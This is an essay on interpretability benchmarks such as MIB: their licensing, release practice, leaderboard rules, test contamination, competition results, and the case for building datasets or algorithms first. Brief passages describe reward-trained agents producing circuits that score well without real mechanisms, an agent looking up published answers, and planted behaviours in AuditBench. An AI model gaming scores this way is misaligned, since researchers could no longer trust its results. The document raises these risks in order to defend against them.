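The terms can also affect whether a benchmark lasts. Google may end the agreement with a user who breaks it, and that user must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. Google lists the banned uses in a separate document, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), and reserves the right to update it. A benchmark's documentation should therefore give the date of the terms as well as the name of the model.

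Newer models avoid some of this. Google released models of up to 31 billion parameters under Apache 2.0 (*Gemma 4*, 2026). But each SAE is trained on a particular model. Gemma Scope is for Gemma 2, and its successor is for Gemma 3 and licensed under CC BY 4.0, according to Google's *Gemma Scope* page. Someone who switches to Gemma 4 for its simpler licence would need other SAEs.

A release can omit the licence text even when the licence is simple. In *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, the user namton1727 pointed out that the repository for one Gemma 4 model had an Apache tag but no copy of the licence. Google's announcement leaves little doubt about the terms, but anyone who redistributes the model under Apache 2.0 must include a copy, so they would need to find one themselves.

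### Stating the terms of a new benchmark

Builders can prevent most of this confusion by stating the terms for each layer, as the Hugging Face page for *AgenticInterpBench* (2026) does. This benchmark tests whether AI agents can explain what each component in a known circuit does, and it takes 84 of its circuits from InterpBench. Its makers put their own annotations under the MIT licence and credit InterpBench for the tasks. They leave the model weights in InterpBench's repository, where Gupta and colleagues released them under CC BY 4.0, so users get the weights with the original terms attached.

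Stanford AIMS Lab's page for *OOD-Prediction*, a dataset that includes IOI and RAVEL prompts, lists the repository's licence as MIT, with an instruction to keep the credits and licences of the material inside it. This is accurate, but every user has to find out what those licences are. A short table of the source, licence and date for each component would take the builder little time and save others from repeating the search.

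### What to put in the release

A benchmark builder can release a fixed list of prompt pairs or a program that generates them. With a fixed list, everyone can test on the same items and inspect them. A generator can make new sentences when the old ones have become too familiar, but two groups may run it with different settings and get different data. For templated tasks like IOI, releasing both works best, with the fixed list for official scores and the generator for fresh tests. ARC's questions have no common template, so a fixed list is the only practical choice.

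Activations are less useful to include in a release. Saving GPT-2 small's residual stream vector after every layer takes about 37 kilobytes per token (768 numbers × 12 layers × 4 bytes). The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so 10,000 sentences of that length would need about 5 gigabytes, compared with less than one megabyte for the text. Researchers could use the saved vectors to train a probe or an SAE, but not to test a patch, because that requires running the later layers again. Anyone with the weights and the prompts can also recreate the vectors.

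Reference circuits take little space, and researchers need them to check an AUROC score. But once the circuits are public, designers can tune their methods to them. *AgenticInterpBench* publishes the correct description of every component with its tasks, so an agent with web access might look up the answers. To prevent this, its organisers would need to restrict the agent's web access or withhold some circuits.

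File formats are worth testing before release. Hugging Face normally lets visitors browse a dataset online, but its viewer can't read *AgenticInterpBench* because some example inputs mix text and numbers. People can still download the files but can't easily look at the data before deciding whether to use it.

Builders must also decide whether users have to log in and accept terms before downloading the data. Google's page for *gemma-2b*, one of the first Gemma models, requires users to do both before they can open the files. A similar requirement on a benchmark would let organisers record who agreed to the terms and would keep out simple web crawlers. It would also complicate automated tests, and it couldn't stop a registered user from posting a copy elsewhere. The requirement makes sense if the terms need acceptance or if the organisers want to keep the items out of training data, but for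 most public prompts it isn't worth the extra step.

### Versions and upkeep

Files change after release, often without a new version number. InterpBench added a file to its IOI model repository in June 2024 and updated it in September. Two researchers who downloaded the model in July and October could have different files under the same name. One of the Gemma Scope repositories has more than 200 recorded changes, including the deletion of folders named "canonical" for several layers. A script that loads an SAE from one of those folders would stop working.

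Hugging Face gives each change to a dataset an identifier, and researchers who report it let others download the same files. A version number with a list of changes is easier to read. For its open-ended version of ARC, AI2 numbered the corrected release 1.1 and explained that it had fixed the content and formatting of some answers. Benchmark maintainers should also state whether old scores are still comparable, because changing even one counterfactual might affect scores, unlike correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation.

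Old versions should also stay online. Google has released a second collection of SAEs, but its *Gemma Scope* documentation still directs people who work on Gemma 2 to the original ones. If Google had replaced the originals, nobody could check results obtained with them. A benchmark's old test items should stay online for the same reason, even after the organisers stop using them for new scores.

### How MIB's private test works

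BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) rules describe how a team in the competition gets a score on MIB's private test set.

1. The team finds its circuits or trains its featurisers on the public data.
2. It saves the results in a Hugging Face repository, with one folder for each combination of task and model in the circuit track. It may enter only some of the tasks and models.
3. It submits a link and a name for the method on the leaderboard's website.
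4. The website checks the format and puts the entry in a queue.
5. The organisers run the entry on the private items and post the score.

A circuit entry is only a list of connections or scores. For a featuriser entry, Arad and colleagues required a trained function, its inverse, and the positions of the features that carry the causal variable. If the relevant token isn't always in the same place, entrants also supply a program that finds it, because they can't list positions for prompts they haven't seen.

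The organisers have to run code written by strangers, and loading some of the accepted model files can also execute hidden commands. A leaderboard should therefore run each entry on an isolated machine without access to the internet or other teams' files. Otherwise, an entry could copy the private prompts it is scored on.

### Tuning methods to the test

MIB's private IOI sentences use new names and objects, so they can expose a method that overfits to the public sentences. For example, a mask might learn to select dimensions that distinguish "Mary" from "John" but respond to few other names. It could then score well on the public sentences and fail on the private ones. Featurisers can overfit in this way more easily than circuits because they may have many thousands of trained weights.

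In MIB, a strong private test score on ARC is weaker evidence against tuning than one on IOI. MIB's public and private ARC test sets are each exactly half the size of AI2's published test sets, and its training and validation sets are the same size as AI2's, so the organisers seem to have split AI2's test questions in two. If so, anyone can identify the private questions by removing the public half from AI2's download. MIB's changed versions of those questions would still be hidden, but they differ only in the letters and order of the options.

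Teams can also tune to a private set indirectly, by submitting many versions and keeping the best. BlackboxNLP limited each team to two valid entries a week, which slows this down. If 20 versions each had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best would score about 90% by luck on 50 items but only about 82% on 1,000. Similar versions tend to make similar errors, so the real advantage would usually be smaller, but small test sets are clearly more vulnerable to this tuning. Organisers could post scores only from a team's final entry, or keep a second private set and use it once a year.

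### Training models on the prompts

Prompts can also leak into the training data of later models. Leaked prompts raise a model's score on a capability benchmark without making it more capable, while in an interpretability benchmark they may change the mechanism that the methods are supposed to find.

A model that has often seen the sentence about Mary and John could learn to output "Mary" from the first few words, regardless of which name occurs twice. MIB's counterfactual, in which Bob gives the apple, begins the same way, so the model would probably still output "Mary". Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the original and 3.3 on the counterfactual. The faithfulness formula divides by the gap between them, which is only 0.2. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.6 differs from the full model by only 0.1, but it would score (3.6 − 3.3) / 0.2 = 1.5, which is almost no evidence of how the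 model tracks names.

The four models currently in MIB can't have been trained on its new prompts, because Mueller and colleagues published the benchmark in 2025, after all four had come out. The models could have been trained on ARC, which appeared in 2018, before any of them. The standard IOI sentence also appears in many interpretability papers, and at least the newer models could have been trained on some of those.

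A private test set also helps keep prompts out of training data, provided the items are new. The organisers can run open models on their own computers, so they don't have to send private prompts to a company that might store them. Public prompts are harder to protect. Some benchmark builders add a unique string of characters to their files so that model developers can find the files and remove them from training data, but this only works if developers cooperate, and it fails when somebody copies the prompts without the string.

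When a benchmark adds a newer model, its organisers should compare the model's results on the published sentences with its results on fresh ones from the same templates. If the logit difference on the counterfactuals is much higher for the published sentences, the model may have memorised them. This check is easy for IOI and arithmetic. For ARC, someone would have to write new science questions of similar difficulty, and a difference in results between the two sets could still come from the questions themselves.

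### What closed weights rule out

Every part of MIB requires access to the subject model's weights. When a model is available only through a chat window or an API, outsiders can't patch it, calculate a gradient, train an SAE on hidden vectors or measure a circuit's faithfulness. They also may not know how many layers and heads the model has, and without those numbers they can't draw the graph that a circuit is chosen from.

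An investigator can still look for a planted behaviour in a closed model by talking to it, as AuditBench's agent does with chat alone, or choose inputs and describe the outputs, as in FIND. These tests compare ways of questioning a model, but they can't show whether an explanation of its internals is correct.

A company could run the benchmark on its own model and report the scores. This would at least show whether rankings from small open models hold for a leading one. But outsiders would have to trust the company's scores, and the organisers would have to either give the company their private prompts or accept results on the public prompts alone.

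A better arrangement would be a service inside the company that runs outside researchers' methods and returns only limited results. The service would have to search for circuits as well as score them, because methods such as EAP-IG need activations and gradients to find a circuit. The company would have to decide how much the service's outputs reveal about the model, and keep the same version of the model available after newer ones replace it so that researchers could repeat the test.

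## Choosing between a new dataset and a new algorithm

Researchers who write prompts, check scores and maintain files for a dataset could instead work on a better discovery method or featuriser. The argument for building datasets comes mainly from other parts of AI, where new data seems to have come shortly before many famous results.

### Six famous results

*Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 Edge essay by Alexander Wissner-Gross, compares the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset for six of these results.

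| Result | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news pages | 0 |
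| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's software matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |

When the breakthroughs came, the algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross infers that good algorithms are often published long before anyone collects the data that shows what they can do. He suggests that putting datasets first could speed up breakthroughs about tenfold.

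These ages depend on what counts as the algorithm. For five of the six results, Wissner-Gross says the system used a "variant" of the old method, and working out the variant may have been the hard part. GoogLeNet's design was new, but its algorithm counts as 25 years old because convolutional networks are that old. The translation data counts as zero years old because Google gathered the pages that year. Any system that learns from recent web pages would get the same figure.

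A short wait between a dataset and a breakthrough doesn't prove that missing data had held up the breakthrough. Google may have gathered 1.8 trillion tokens because it already had a method that could use them. The comparison also doesn't account for computers becoming much faster over the period. Finally, a list of six successes can't show how many good datasets led to no breakthrough within three years. Finding out would require starting from a list of datasets instead of breakthroughs.

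Wissner-Gross presents his conclusion as a hypothesis, and his own forecast helps test it. He thought that, given the right data, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough for machines to write long creative works and pass standardised exams within a few years. The language models that now do both learned from far more text than earlier systems, so the forecast was partly right about data. But they also use the transformer, an algorithm that didn't exist until 2017.

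The most serious difficulty for interpretability is that the systems themselves learned from or used his six datasets, whereas MIB's prompts mainly serve to score methods, and GPT-2 small learns nothing from them. The two uses can overlap, since researchers have also used ImageNet and the Atari games to compare systems, and DAS learns its directions from MIB's training pairs. But evidence that training data leads to more capable systems does not support the claim that test data leads to better explanations.

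### Shared tasks with a referee

Another argument for datasets is that shared test data helps a field make progress. The statistician David Donoho, drawing on the linguist Mark Liberman, credits much of the progress in fields such as speech recognition to what he calls the common task framework. Competitors work on the same task with public training data, and a referee scores their entries on data they can't see. Everyone can tell whether a change helped, so small improvements add up.

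MIB has all three parts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) agree in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that benchmarks are a proven way to make incremental improvements elsewhere in machine learning. In interpretability, however, researchers rarely know which components a trained model really uses, so a benchmark has to score a substitute such as faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that faithfulness can rank the worse of two circuits higher.

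Machine translation is a closer comparison than speech recognition, because a sentence can have many good translations. Translation researchers relied on human judges before they adopted automatic scores such as BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with human translations. BLEU is imperfect, but bilingual readers can check whether it gives better translations higher scores. Interpretability researchers can make a similar check only with models built to contain known circuits, such as those in InterpBench, so the common-task argument is strongest for benchmarks that include such models.

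Even this assumes there is a right answer to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth. If two explanations of a trained model can be equally valid, a competition could still show which is more useful, but it would be wrong to mark either as an error.

### How scarce the datasets are

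Researchers were calling for standard benchmarks in 2024, but they didn't agree on what to measure. For circuits alone, the candidates included faithfulness, completeness, minimality, performance on new kinds of data, and how easily people understand the result. When Mueller and colleagues introduced MIB in 2025, they said no large-scale benchmark for circuits existed.

The field also has no agreed set of networks to study in depth, equivalent to the fruit flies and mice that biologists use. Sharkey and colleagues say an ideal network would be open, need little compute to run and be representative of other systems. It would also have public training data and several copies trained from different random seeds. GPT-2 meets only some of these conditions.

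Barez and colleagues discuss MIB, RAVEL, AxBench and SAEBench, but still conclude that the field lacks widely accepted standards. One reason is that methods describe the same behaviour in different units, such as attention heads, single neurons or learned features, which makes their results hard to compare. The table gives counts of some of the best-known public sets by what they test.

| What the set tests | Public sets | Number |
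|---|---|---|
| Circuits in models with a built-in mechanism | TracrBench, InterpBench | 2 |
| Circuits in naturally trained language models | MIB's circuit track | 1 |
| Descriptions of functions or components | FIND, AgenticInterpBench | 2 |
| Features and concepts | CausalGym, RAVEL, SAEBench, sae-probes, AxBench, CE-Bench, MIB's featuriser track | 7 |
| Investigations of planted behaviours | AuditBench | 1 |

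The shortage is clearest for circuits in naturally trained models. Far more datasets exist for features, but they are not all independent. For example, MIB and SAEBench both reuse RAVEL. Among the datasets with known mechanisms, most of InterpBench's programs come from TracrBench, and AgenticInterpBench includes circuits from InterpBench. A mistake in an early dataset can therefore spread to several later ones.

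None of these sets measures whether people understand an explanation. Barez and colleagues propose a way to do so, in which people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people are right 70% of the time with the explanation and 55% without it, its utility is 15 percentage points. Barez and colleagues admit that such studies are slow and expensive. The result also depends on who takes part, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean little to a doctor. A shared set of explanations and test inputs would at least save each research group from designing its own study.

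### Why there are so few

Circuit discovery has probably stayed on a few standard tasks mainly because new ones take so much work to create. *CircuitKIT* (2026) attributes this to the work of writing prompt pairs. Sharkey and colleagues say more generally that researchers have struggled to test their hypotheses properly because testing takes so much time and mental effort.

Paying for more labour doesn't fully solve the problem, though. ImageNet's creators could pay people to label more pictures, but there is nobody to hire who already knows which circuit a language model uses. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, compares its results with circuits found by people only "where they exist".

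This kind of method especially needs an independent answer key. Its agents earn rewards for circuits that look good, so they may learn to produce circuits that score well without finding a real mechanism. *MechRL* includes two other checks that don't need an answer key: disabling the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should be unfaithful. These checks can expose some false circuits, but the damage from disabling a circuit was an unreliable guide in the tests by Shi and colleagues.

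Academic incentives may also affect the choice. Wissner-Gross writes that work on algorithms has brought more attention, funding and career advancement than work on datasets, but he gives no figures. Benchmark papers can still appear in good venues. MIB appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest conferences, and CE-Bench is in the *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025).

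It is harder to get credit for maintaining a benchmark after publication. A leaderboard needs repairs to keep working, but researchers can't publish papers about them. The MIB leaderboard, which the organisers run from their Hugging Face account, mib-bench, had 108 recorded changes from five contributors by August 2025. Recent changes included fixes for ARC submissions and for inconsistent variable names in IOI and RAVEL.

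In their report on the 2025 competition, Arad and colleagues thank the Azrieli Foundation, Open Philanthropy, Google, the European Research Council and others for fellowships, awards and research grants. They don't describe any of this support as money for running the leaderboard. Funders might pay to maintain a benchmark if somebody asked. Until they do, it probably depends on people whose main job is something else.

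### Four teams and ten methods

The BlackboxNLP competition is a small test of whether a shared dataset speeds up progress. It invited new techniques for finding circuits and causal variables, and was meant to encourage rigorous evaluation. Four teams entered ten methods. Three teams submitted a total of eight methods for finding circuits, and one submitted two featurisers.

The low number of entrants is only weak evidence that researchers were held back mainly by something other than a lack of datasets. MIB was only a few months old, and other researchers have used its prompts or code in their own papers without entering the competition.

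Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in a *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper on ensembles, combined methods that already existed. They tried three ways of doing this:

- **Parallel.** Average each edge's scores from EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations.
- **Sequential.** Use the scores from EAP-IG-inputs as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower and more precise method that learns which edges to keep.
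- **Hybrid.** Average the scores from all three EAP methods and the pruning method.

A second team mostly kept the same edge scores but changed how it selected edges. It resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples. It then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the strongest positive edges and filled the rest with the edges with the largest absolute scores. Finally, it used integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to choose the whole circuit at once instead of picking edges greedily.

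In another *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues developed Isolating Path Effects (IPE), a method that scores complete paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.

The table gives CPR (higher is better) on the three combinations that all the teams entered. MIB has circuit scores for 11 combinations, counting addition and subtraction as one task.

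| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Combinations with a CPR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching (baseline) | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 3 |
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 11 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 3 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 3 |
| New edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 9 |
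| IPE | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 3 |

The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2, at 2.43 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs, but this is only 0.13 above the best baseline, exact edge patching (2.30). On CMD, the ensemble and EAP-IG-inputs both score 0.03. The ensemble is therefore better than EAP-IG-inputs at finding components that favour the right answer, but no better at reproducing GPT-2's behaviour.

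Edge selection improved CPR over EAP-IG-inputs on seven of the nine combinations the team entered. On CMD, it did better on three, tied on three and did worse on three. The worst of these scores was 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where plain EAP scored 0.09 and random circuits 0.74. The same method scored 0.07 in Gemma and 0.08 in Qwen, so the task alone doesn't explain the poor result. With only 110 training prompts, resampling may have discarded edges that are important in Llama, but nobody has tested this.

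Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner and that the best method depends on the score. This is better supported than their claim that every entry matched or beat even the strongest baselines, which is too generous given the 0.45 and IPE's results in Qwen.

IPE's results show what a shared dataset can reveal. It recovered the published IOI circuit and scored well on IOI in GPT-2, so a paper that tested only this case would have reported a success. On the same task in Qwen, its CPR was 0.35, about a fifth of the score for EAP-IG-inputs. Brunello and colleagues also found that replacing paths worked better than removing them in GPT-2, but they found no significant difference in Qwen and said they needed larger experiments.

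### What the empty cells hide

The five competition entries in the table are missing 34 of their 55 possible CPR scores. None has a score for ARC in Llama, which includes the hardest task in the circuit track. None has a score on the model with a built-in circuit either, so the competition gave no evidence about whether the new methods find a known mechanism more often.

Arad and colleagues warn against assuming that the methods were too slow for the missing cases. The teams may have lacked memory or access to graphics processors before the deadline. Nobody measured how long each method took. Running time matters for ensembles because they run several methods to produce one answer.

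Letting teams choose their tasks makes it easier for small groups to take part, but it also lets teams report only the cases where their method works well, which Barez and colleagues complain researchers often do. Organisers could require every team to enter a small core set, with at least one built model and one less familiar task, and leave the larger models optional.

### Gains from new featurisers

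The featuriser results are better evidence for new algorithms. The only team in this track extended DAS by passing features through a non-linear function during training. One version used only tanh, and the other added a small neural network to it. The table shows IIA as a percentage, averaged over layers.

| Causal variable | Model | DAS | With tanh alone | With a small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
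| City's continent | Llama | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| City's country | Llama | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| City's language | Llama | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Option's position | Llama | 77 | – | 81 |
| Option's position | Qwen | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| Answer letter | Qwen | 86 | 90 | 89 |
| Carried digit | Llama | 54 | 53 | – |

The new featurisers scored 8 to 12 points higher than DAS on the questions about cities, but they were no better at finding the carried digit, which DAS could barely find.

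Arad and colleagues are cautious about these gains because a flexible featuriser can find variables that the model doesn't have. The simpler version did about as well as the one with a small network, so the extra flexibility probably didn't produce most of the gain. That is reassuring, but Arad and colleagues still ask for more controls. The new algorithm has created a need for a new test, and running both versions on networks with shuffled weights would be a good start.

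Wissner-Gross would expect a new dataset to reveal the value of old algorithms. The ensembles and edge selection partly fit that pattern, since resampling and integer programming are much older than MIB. IPE and the new featurisers fit it less well, although MIB was still useful for measuring them. The competition can't show how much MIB sped up progress, because it had so few entries and there is no comparable field without a benchmark.

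In November 2025, Arad and colleagues wrote that the leaderboard would stay open. It is unclear how active it has been in 2026, or whether anyone has held a second competition. A second competition would be more informative than the first because it could show whether improvements accumulate from year to year, as the common-task account predicts.

### The case for new methods first

Opponents of early standards worry that researchers will optimise whatever the first popular benchmark measures. Mueller and colleagues accept that a benchmark is "a claim" about what a field should consider important. MIB's claim is that methods should locate mechanisms and concepts precisely and confirm them by intervention. SAEs do poorly by that standard, but they can suggest concepts no researcher had thought to look for. If MIB had appeared several years earlier, fewer people might have developed SAEs.

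Sharkey and colleagues raise a similar concern about small models and narrow tasks. Studying them closely makes results easier to check, but it can favour methods that fail in more realistic settings. They recommend also pursuing practical goals, such as finding a fault in a model or changing its behaviour, and comparing interpretability methods with the best alternatives. AuditBench follows this approach, and interpretability tools looked much weaker in its results than they might have if they had been compared only with each other.

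More test data can't fix every failure. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that most discovery algorithms come without rigorous guarantees. A circuit may match the model on every test prompt but stop matching after a tiny change to the input. No finite dataset can rule this out, because there are infinitely many such changes. The paper therefore proposes discovery methods with provable guarantees.

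*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that circuits change when researchers swap in equivalent examples. A benchmark can measure this instability, but removing it requires a new method, so the paper develops one with stability guarantees.

Neither case makes datasets unnecessary. *Certified Circuits* cites earlier measurements of how much circuits change, including those by Méloux and colleagues, as evidence that the problem is real. A guarantee covers only the property that was proved. A perfectly stable circuit could still leave out half of the mechanism, so researchers would also need to test certified circuits on models with known answers.

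The amount of computation that current methods require is a stronger reason to put methods first. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of interpretable replacement for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours, and they consider this impractical for the largest models. A circuit benchmark for such a large model would be of little use if no method could finish the task.

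### When each choice makes sense

The best choice depends on what is stopping researchers from learning more about a particular model or behaviour.

| Situation | Better investment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Methods disagree, and nobody knows which is right | Dataset with known mechanisms | Another method would add one more answer to the dispute |
| The leading methods have nearly perfect scores | Harder dataset, or a stricter score | A better method would have no room to show its advantage |
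| A new method has worked only on a familiar model | Neither: run it on existing datasets first | It may fail elsewhere, as IPE did |
| Every method fails on a task whose answer is known | Algorithm | The test is sound, so the methods are at fault |
| No method can run on the model of interest | Algorithm | There would be nothing to score |
| Users need a guarantee for all inputs of some kind | Algorithm | A finite test can't provide one |
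| Researchers disagree about what a good explanation is | Several small datasets | A single large one would fix an arbitrary standard |

IOI is now in the second situation. In each of MIB's four models, at least one method has a CMD between 0.01 and 0.03. Researchers would learn very little from another method that improves this by 0.01, although a score for the smallest circuits might still separate the leading methods. The harder ARC questions leave more room for improvement in Llama, where the best CMD in the competition tables is 0.18.

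The carried digit shows why it can help to build a dataset before an algorithm. Its low scores could mean that the featurisers are too weak or that the models add without carrying. A researcher who starts by designing a more powerful featuriser might spend months looking for something that isn't there. A quicker first step would be to train a few small models to carry, using InterpBench's method, and run the existing featurisers on them. If the featurisers miss the carry in these models, a better one is worth developing. If they find it easily, the next step is to question whether Llama and Gemma add the way people learn to at school.
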